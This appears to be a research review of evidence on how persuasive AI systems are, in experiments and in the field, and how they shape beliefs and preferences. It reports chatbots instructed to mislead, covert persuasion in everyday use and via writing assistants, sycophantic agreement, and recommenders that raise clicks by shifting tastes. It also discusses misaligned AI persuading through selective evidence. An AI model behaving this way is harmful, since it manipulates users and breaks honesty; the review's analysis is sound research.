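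In one version, the fifth question was one each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI system now argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it persuaded.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to discount the bad adviser. Those who didn't followed an adviser that had been wrong every time at least as readily as one that had been right every time (the 10-point difference could be due to chance). These results don't really contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because each group contained only about 40 to 60 students, too few to detect a decline of a point or two per question.

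The 67% is also worrying. Students learned from feedback to trust a good adviser, who then talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A persuader could exploit this by being accurate wherever users can check and misleading them only where they can't.

The students had some ability to judge arguments. In the first conversation, before the AI system had a track record, it talked them out of a confidently held wrong answer 84% of the time and out of a confidently held right answer 57% of the time. This difference disappeared on questions they were unsure about, which probably explains why Costello and colleagues, who recruited only undecided people, found so little advantage for the truth.

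Students were worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. Even with feedback, they thought the bad adviser was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. The distinction matters because an incompetent adviser may be more reliable on other topics than a dishonest one.

### The Cognitive Trojan Horse

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) suggests why vigilance might work poorly against chatbots even when nobody intends to deceive. People judge speakers partly by cues. Someone who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, someone who attends patiently to your problem usually cares about it, and someone with nothing to gain has little reason to mislead you. A chatbot can easily produce all of these cues, whether or not its answer is good. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals", because the fluency is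 real but doesn't indicate what it would in a person.

A listener who judges a chatbot's fluency as she would a person's will trust the chatbot too much. The chatbot is fluent about everything, so its fluency is no evidence that a particular answer is right. Like the buyer who mistook the paid seller for an honest reviewer, she has misjudged her source, and she won't notice the mistake.

People already discount some signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim to have the best product. Maynard argues that a chatbot's signals are harder to discount because they look as if they took effort, they respond to the user's own question, and no salesman is visible. The company behind the chatbot may well have something to gain, but users may not know this. In the experiments by Oktar and colleagues, the participants who discounted interested advisers could do so because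 the researchers had told them about the advisers' bonus.

Maynard adds that people may ask the chatbot whether something is true instead of checking for themselves, and that training a chatbot to please its users can make it too agreeable.

Research supports some of this. Maynard cites research showing that people find fluent statements more credible. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely", than human persuaders did, and that this statistically accounted for part of its advantage over them. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

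The claim that these cues get past vigilance is still conjecture. A simpler explanation is that chatbots give people more reasons, which people weigh in the usual way. Claude wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. Costello and colleagues also point to evidence that AI systems persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, or what look like facts. If so, people still evaluate the argument, but they can't check its premises during a conversation. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the arguments fixed and varying only how fluent and friendly the chatbot is.

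The evidence so far leans against Maynard's further speculation that cognitively sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thought were the best at resisting, and Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were persuaded slightly less.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a related conjecture, under the name "Epistemia", that people who rely on generated answers start to judge claims by whether they sound right instead of whether the evidence supports them.

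### Does distrust of AI protect people?

Maynard allows that much of human vigilance is learned. People became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they could become more sceptical of chatbots too. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade. This fits the idea that people learn caution from experience, although frequent users may differ from other people in other ways.

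People also bring their own ideas about how AI works, which researchers call folk theories. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier study in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it that it "can't distinguish nuance" and that it believed whatever anyone wrote down. Wardle and colleagues expect people to defer to a chatbot if they think it draws on all available knowledge, and to resist it before hearing any argument if they think it is politically biased.

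The transcripts are good evidence that some people stay suspicious of a fluent chatbot. But a few quotations can't show how common this suspicion is, and these participants used it to reject a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories. That fits Mercier's view that people err mostly by rejecting good information.

Distrusting whatever seems to come from an AI system is a blunt defence. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that people's susceptibility to misinformation appeared unrelated to whether they attributed a health text to AI. People recognised accurate AI-written text as AI-written 70% of the time, but pseudoscientific text only 49% of the time, perhaps because precise language sounds more like a machine. Someone who rejected everything that sounded like AI would therefore reject a larger share of the accurate text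 than of the pseudoscience.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI system doesn't seem to be enough either. Costello and colleagues' participants knew this, and most of the chatbots still moved them by 12 points or more when arguing for a conspiracy theory.

### Would convincing arguments still be evidence?

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that within our lifetimes AI systems could plausibly become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. It argues that this would damage even the beliefs people form by following good arguments.

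The reasoning relies on what philosophers call undercutting defeat, in which new information removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Finding an argument convincing is normally some reason to accept its conclusion, because convincing arguments are easier to produce for true claims than for false ones. Suppose people can produce a convincing argument for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Someone who is 50% confident in a claim should then become 75% confident after hearing a convincing argument for it. If an AI system can produce convincing arguments for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one from it should raise her confidence only to 51%.

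Vigilance can't recover what she has lost. If she gives such arguments almost no weight, she can avoid being misled, but she also learns almost nothing from the sound ones. The article adds that persuasive AI could worsen motivated reasoning, which seems likely because anyone could ask it for a convincing case for what they already want to believe.

How close present systems are to this depends on the listener. The undecided people in the conspiracy experiments moved about as far towards falsehoods as away from them, so finding an argument convincing gave them little evidence that it was true. The students in the first conversations with GPT-4.5 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so a convincing argument still gave them some evidence of the right answer.

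McKenna's main concern in *Sophistry on Steroids?* is that a few powerful actors could use AI to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss public questions, even if each argument were no better than a human one. McKenna considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown because research finds it roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. That premise has weakened since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found AI systems out-persuading skilled people in 2026.

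The LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that the truth will win out, partly because an AI system could persuade without explicit lies by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. A sceptical reply compares AI systems to technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats from their own field. Politicians know this, so the advisers have influence without being extremely persuasive. The comparison is reassuring only if people come to know an AI system's biases as well as politicians know their advisers'. But the students who received no feedback did not learn to discount GPT-4.5, even when it had been wrong every time.

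## How far does AI move people's views, in experiments and outside them?

In experiments, one conversation with an AI system typically moves people's political views by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers who have looked for effects this large outside experiments have mostly not found them. Sceptics see this as evidence that people are hard to manipulate, but whether the sceptics are right depends on why the effects are smaller outside experiments.

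### Single conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, then exchanged messages with one of 19 LLMs, which argued for an assigned side. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges, or about nine minutes.

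Compared with a control group, the newest version of GPT-4o in the study moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a predicted gain of about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Refining a model after its main training could add more. The researchers raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9 by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies. This supports the sceptics' premise that all sides can get persuasive AI, since a campaign wouldn't need the largest model.

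Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point, while telling the model to give facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

People's views of candidates seem harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), the *Nature* study that Rand co-authored, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans chat for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, which the think tank AEI describes as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections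 in Canada and Poland, perhaps because American voters had already heard a great deal about Trump.

Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from older studies is risky because the participants and methods differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both in one experiment. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the effect was 13.6 points for conversations and 5.9 for the video. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the video's figure was adapted from an earlier study.

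Across the two experiments, with 19,145 participants and seven models, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, so some of their lead over the video may be due to the extra information they gave.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had training, time to prepare and money at stake. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three used ten UK policy questions. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

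| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
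| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI at human length and speed | None | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | None | About 13 points |

The debaters also chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Coached debaters made about 50% more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimate that even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was 4 points less persuasive than the AI.

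Most of this advantage came from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Both people and AI systems tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, though this correlation can't show whether readers weighed each claim or were just impressed by the number.

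AI systems may therefore have a much smaller advantage where people read only a line or two, as they often do with text messages and social media posts.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. This is useful evidence because a change in attitudes need not lead to a change in behaviour, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But it is easy to persuade someone to give away part of a small bonus.

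### What happens when nobody has to listen?

Political scientists had reasons to expect smaller effects in the field. Kalla and Broockman had found an average effect of zero both in their 2018 meta-analysis of campaigning and in nine field experiments of their own. They found effects mainly in two circumstances. Campaigns could persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable people. They could also persuade voters long before the election, but that effect faded.

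Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

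Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

This is probably the best evidence so far on the objection to the sceptics that an AI system people already consult has their attention before politics comes up. Participants used the chatbot for weeks, and it still barely changed their views. Attending to a chatbot while it fixes a spreadsheet is evidently different from attending to its views on economic policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

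The experiment covered only one policy, though, and the covert chatbot raised it only when the conversation gave it an opportunity. A chatbot that raised the subject unprompted might have more effect, or might annoy users into leaving. Some people ask chatbots about politics directly. Their conversations may be closer to the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, except that these users may not realise the chatbot is taking a side.

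AI has been more persuasive than people in at least one field experiment. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, a large online study from 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The comments changed posters' minds at three to six times the human rate. The experiment drew strong criticism because the forum's users had not agreed to take part. The forum is also an unusual place to test persuasion, since everyone who posts there asks for counterarguments and promises to consider them.

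### The 2026 US midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 congressional elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, so many viewers may not have known it was used (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

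Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this spending achieved little. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that campaigns acknowledged the advertisements were not very effective.

The election result is weak evidence either way. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a poll would already include any voters the advertisements had persuaded by then. Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements. Spending on AI-generated advertisements was also small, at less than 3% of the cycle's total advertising spending, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put at more than $7 billion.

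In the experiments, conversational AI persuaded people by answering their objections and supplying dozens of claims over a quarter of an hour. An AI-generated advertisement can't do either, so its failure to persuade viewers would be weak evidence about conversational AI.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes political campaigns using chatbots to hold thousands of text conversations with voters a day, sometimes to persuade them and sometimes just to record their concerns. But in one campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

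If that campaign texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply, and between 170 and 340 would stay for an hour. If the chatbot changed the minds of 20% of those who replied, as in the immigration experiment, it would win over 340 people, or about one in 300 of those texted. If it changed the minds of 20% of only those who stayed, it would win over between 34 and 68. These figures are probably too high, because votes are harder to change than views on a single policy.

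虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, describes a similar problem, reporting that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI system about politics.

### State influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have strong motives to use persuasive AI and few scruples. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, which covered five covert operations that had used its models. The report rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that lead to a policy change or a call for violence. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

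This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that distribution limits propaganda more than production does. However, OpenAI could report only on operations it had caught, and operations that attract little notice may be harder to catch. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, and the operators mostly used them to write posts. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, and the 2024 results provide little evidence about how well those conversations work.

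Counting fake accounts also doesn't measure how much they change people's views. Tadepalli mentions hundreds that posted against restrictions on exporting chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That doubt seems plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the accounts' effect.

### Why are the effects outside experiments so much smaller?

Lack of attention explains much of the gap. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes and are paid for their time. Outside experiments, a campaign has to get voters to reply at all, and most don't. The Reddit experiment fits this explanation, because AI did well in a place where people had asked for an argument.

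People who sign up for an experiment to discuss politics with a stranger may also be more open to persuasion than those who would never do so. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they found the AI's advantage held in participants' first sessions and in nearly all the groups they compared.

Many participants may also have had weak opinions. Few people have thought hard about most of the 707 issues in the 2025 experiments, and a person with no settled view can move 10 points without giving up anything important. The smaller effects on American voters' views of Trump and Harris support this explanation. But weak opinions can't fully explain the shifts, because in the 2026 experiments 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

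Kalla's experiment assigned people to the groups at random, so those who met the covert chatbot should have been much like those who had the open conversation. Differences in who took part, or in how strongly they held their views, can't explain why the open conversation produced a shift ten times as large. A better explanation is exposure, since the open conversation concentrated on the policy while the covert chatbot could address it only when it came up. Both shifts could still be smaller in the general public, because the participants chose to take part and may have had weak opinions.

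Effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

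Repeated conversations could partly offset this decay. If each week's conversation moved someone by 1 point and 80% of the accumulated effect survived from one week to the next, about 41% of a single conversation's effect would remain after four weeks. Eight weekly conversations would then produce a total shift of about 4.2 points instead of 8. With more conversations, the shift would approach 5 points but never exceed it, and would stay near 5 as long as the weekly conversations continued. An AI system that someone consults every week might therefore sustain a shift that a campaign contacting a voter once could not.

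The effect may last longer than this, because forgetting seems to slow down. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, about 1% would remain after five months, but the 2026 follow-up found about 14% remaining after five to ten months. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated political conversations with AI add up in this way.

### How much of the gap is due to vigilance?

Vigilance reduces AI persuasion when people have a reason to be vigilant. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive when participants first saw a card disclosing its persuasive intent and exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning offered some protection.

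People may not put up much resistance without such help. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI system and others believed they were talking to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI system argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people often said that an AI system could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change its mind.

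In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Laboratory conditions may lower people's guard further. In an earlier chatbot experiment, participants knew the conversation was part of a scientific study, which PsyPost notes could have made the AI seem more neutral than it would elsewhere.

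People could well be more suspicious outside experiments, but suspicion of the speaker's motives is a poor explanation for Kalla's result. People who don't know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them have less reason to discount what it tells them. If suspicion were the main obstacle, covert arguments should therefore have had more effect than open ones, but they had far less. People might still have rejected the covert arguments on their merits, but then it is hard to see why they accepted so much of the open conversation.

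The campaign texts are harder to interpret. A voter who ignores a message may distrust the sender, as Mercier's account would predict, or may be busy. Either protects her from that message, but only distrust could still protect her when she later looks for an answer herself.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people who ignore the campaign. They still did not think chatbots had substantially greater potential for mass persuasion, because ordinary methods such as television advertising were much easier to scale up than chatbot conversations, which need willing participants.

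A basic estimate of the cost per persuaded voter divides the cost of starting a conversation with a voter by the chance that the conversation changes her mind. If it costs $10 to get a voter to talk and 20% of those who talk change their minds, each persuaded voter costs $50. A better model that persuades 30% would reduce this to about $33. But if voters became harder to reach and each conversation cost $20, the cost per persuaded voter would rise to about $67 even with the better model.

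The chatbots in the 2025 study were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. The newer models tested in 2026 were more persuasive, so these cost estimates may now be too high. But they may be too low for a campaign that needs the effect to last, because each vote costs about seven times as much if only 14% of the effect remains on election day. The effect of advertisements fades too, so chatbots aren't necessarily worse value.

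The calculation is very different for a company that runs a popular chatbot, because its users come to it. Suppose making the chatbot argue covertly for a policy cost the company 10 cents per user over eight weeks. If this persuaded only 1% of users, as the shift in Kalla's experiment might suggest, each persuaded person would cost $10. The company would also risk losing customers if anyone found out, but this could still be the cheapest way to persuade people, even with a very weak effect.

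### When would a small effect matter?

Small shifts can decide close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. In an election with 10 million voters, 3 million of whom use the same chatbot, if the chatbot led 1% of those users to switch from one candidate to the other, 30,000 votes would switch and the margin would change by 60,000, or 0.6 percentage points. That would decide only a very close contest, and only if nothing pushed voters the other way.

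Kalla's 1-point result doesn't directly apply to this example, because it concerns a policy and his chatbot argued against whatever view each person already held. A chatbot that favoured one candidate would often be talking to people who already supported that candidate.

An effect of this size would also be hard to detect. An experiment that simply compared two groups would need about 39,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of finding a 1-point shift on a question that divides people evenly. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would reduce that number, but Kalla had only 3,160 people across three groups, so the true effect of his covert chatbot could be zero or noticeably larger than 1 point.

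## Does vigilance protect preferences, or only beliefs?

In most of the experiments so far, a chatbot made arguments about a policy, a candidate or a conspiracy theory, and people could accept or reject its claims. But people also come to want things because they have seen them often, are used to them, enjoyed them last time, got them by default, or see friends enjoying them. This can happen without anyone making a claim, which leaves vigilant people little to evaluate.

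So even a listener who never believed a falsehood could end up with preferences that someone else chose for her. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the evidence is good for some of these routes but limited for others.

### Liking by association

People sometimes come to like a thing more after seeing it alongside something pleasant, an effect psychologists call evaluative conditioning. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people who see an unfamiliar soda brand with a pleasant picture and may then like the soda better. *Why Do We Like the iPhone?* (Walther, Weil and Langer, 2011) discusses the same process as a source of everyday preferences.

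It is much less certain that this works on people who don't notice the pairing. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio reported in 2001 that it did, using a task in which participants watched for a target image while the pairs appeared among the distractions. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. It found a small effect when the original criterion was used to exclude participants who had noticed the pairs, but no effect under three other criteria. In a 2022 reanalysis listed in FORRT's catalogue of replications, Kurdi and colleagues concluded that the measures of awareness were poor and that no criterion gave unambiguous evidence of conditioning without awareness.

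That is only partly reassuring, because a viewer may notice that an advertisement puts a car next to a beautiful coastline and still have no claim to reject. She could try to ignore the coastline, but *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists how much control people have over the effect once they notice the pairing among the most important open questions, along with whether conditioning matters much in everyday life. In *Sonic Influence on Initially Neutral Brands*, participants' own ratings of brands did not change after up to 16 rounds of pairing the brands with sounds, although recordings of their brain activity showed an effect.

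### Habits that people carry with them

Better evidence comes from people who move between regions. In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied why brands of packaged goods sell well in some places and badly in others. A brand may be cheaper or easier to find in one region, or people there may have come to prefer it. Migrants help to separate these explanations because they have the same brands and prices available as lifelong residents but used to shop elsewhere.

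Where people had lived before still affected what they bought. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute 40% of the geographic variation in market shares to brand preferences, which they call highly persistent. If that average held for a brand with 60% of the market in one state and 40% in another, preferences would account for 8 of the 20 percentage points, and current conditions such as price, availability and advertising for the other 12.

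None of this has to involve manipulation. A shopper may keep buying the same ketchup because she knows it is fine. But past exposure evidently still affects her choices after she has left the place where it happened, and checking new messages doesn't undo a preference she already has. Vigilance may even protect the old preference by making her discount a rival's advertisement.

This matters for AI systems that choose on people's behalf. A shopping assistant that picked a household's first brand of coffee might influence which coffee the household buys for years without making any claims about the brand.

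### Writing assistants that change the writer's mind

Defaults work because people tend to accept the option that takes the least effort. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether text suggestions could influence opinions in a similar way. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested text from GPT-3 whenever they paused and could accept it by pressing a key. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for one side.

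In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. On the full scale of answers, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD the other way. Few people noticed the slant. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who probably disagreed.

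People's posts differed from the first sentence onwards. If the assistant had won them over with good arguments, their posts should have drifted towards its view as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues think that people may partly have inferred their opinions from their own behaviour, as self-perception theory predicts. For example, someone who noticed that she was writing in favour of social media would conclude that she liked it.

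*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in education. An assistant that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the effect of the more persuasive chatbots in political conversations. Opinions moved less in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

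The second experiment measured people's views weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in their views, which is surprising because a general warning had given people some protection against persuasive chatbots.

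Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the latest suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic. One said that without the assistant they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech. Another argued against the assistant, but this meant writing about the points it had raised.

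The median user took only 28 words of a 112-word essay from the assistant, yet the essays' topics followed those of the suggestions. People felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant offered.

These writers were vigilant in the sense that they checked each suggestion before accepting it. But checking suggestions one at a time can't correct for a biased selection, just as checking the seller's best review couldn't. A writer who is warned learns that the selection is biased but not what is missing, and by the end the argument is partly in her own words.

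The experiments provide less clear evidence about preferences than about beliefs. The suggestions contained claims, and an opinion on whether social media is good for society combines values with beliefs about its effects. Views on the death penalty may be closer to values, but they can also depend on whether someone thinks executions deter murder.

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) extends the worry to what people can imagine wanting, arguing that AI systems can make some social arrangements seem inevitable and alternatives less plausible. For example, a student who asks an assistant about careers may never consider the ones it leaves out, even though nobody has told her anything false about them. This argument is a conjecture about long-term effects, which the writing experiments did not test.

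### Recommenders that change what they are meant to learn

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products people see, and train on what they click, watch or buy. The usual aim is to learn people's preferences and satisfy them. But a system rewarded for clicks over a long period can also get more clicks by changing those preferences.

Suppose a viewer clicks on 20% of the comedies she sees and 10% of the horror films. Each horror film she sees makes her 1 percentage point more likely to click on the next, up to 40%, while her interest in comedies stays the same. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click shows her a comedy. Over 100 recommendations, though, comedies would get 20 clicks and horror films about 35, so a system that maximizes total clicks shows her horror films. It only has to find that viewers who have seen a lot of horror click more often, which doesn't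 require any concept of her taste.

She may well enjoy the horror films, but her clicks now partly measure how much the system has changed her.

Evidence that real recommenders shift users' preferences is patchy. In *SimUSER* (2025), an LLM simulated 50 users browsing a service that recommended only action and horror. The simulated users came to rate those genres higher, mostly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This shows little about people, because the LLM may have reproduced an effect described in its training data.

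*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a real platform. A temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort, changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from this behaviour and changed the mix of content in users' feeds, and their engagement remained different after the campaign ended. The campaign's designers wanted to promote a social good, but they ended up making the platform more engaging. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief intervention into a lasting change in behaviour. But the experiment measured engagement rather than preferences, so people may have wanted the same things as before and found more of them in their feeds.

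*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that large experiments on political attitudes have reached opposite conclusions, with some finding no short-term effect. It also describes a pattern that individuals would find hard to detect, in which a recommender broadens each person's choices while concentrating everyone's on the same items. Suppose ten readers have each read five novels that none of the others has read, and a recommender gets all ten to read the same two bestsellers. Each reader now has wider experience, but two books account for 20 of the group's 70 readings. The readers' tastes may converge even though none of them has reason to complain.

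### Attachment to a chatbot

People often adopt the tastes of those they are close to, and they also trust those people more. In the experiments by Oktar and colleagues, people gave more weight to advice from a close friend or partner than to advice from a stranger, which is sensible because friends usually care what happens to us. A chatbot that felt like a friend could gain the same trust whether or not its maker cared about the user's interests.

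In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) review research on how chatbots' manner affects users. In a healthcare study, some groups of users felt more affection for a chatbot that acted as a peer rather than an expert, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that overly agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more often than other people did, and that users trusted and preferred them. These chatbots also left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts with others.

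The last result comes closest to showing a change in what people want. Someone who had been thinking of making up with her sister may stop wanting to after a chatbot agrees that she did nothing wrong. Vigilance offers little protection here, because people have less reason to question a message that fits what they already think.

Users' own ratings may not reveal the problem either. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people rated conversations with moderate or high "disempowerment potential" above those with an ordinary helpful assistant. Such conversations could lead people to false beliefs or to actions at odds with their values. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings might unintentionally make it worse for users. But a rating given after a conversation can't show whether years of attachment would change what someone wants from life.

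### Galbraith and Hayek on who creates wants

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that producers in rich countries create many of the wants they satisfy, which he called the "dependence effect". He reasoned that if people want something only because firms make and promote it, the want can't be very urgent, and society might do better to spend the money on public services.

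Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex, but denied that this makes those wants worthless. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, and schools deliberately teach children to like literature, yet literature still has value. By the same reasoning, a preference isn't bad just because AI influenced it.

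Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Each producer tries to shape consumers' wants, but its success depends on what other producers do and on many other influences. Wants emerge partly from "the joint but uncoordinated efforts of the producers", and the consumer still chooses among their offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could decide what consumers want.

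This part of the reply depends on having many producers. If ten coffee companies advertise in a town, none of them can decide what the town drinks. If one AI assistant orders the coffee for 80% of households, its maker has much more influence over what people drink, even with the same ten brands on sale. The maker might use that power well, but competition between the brands would no longer be the reason.

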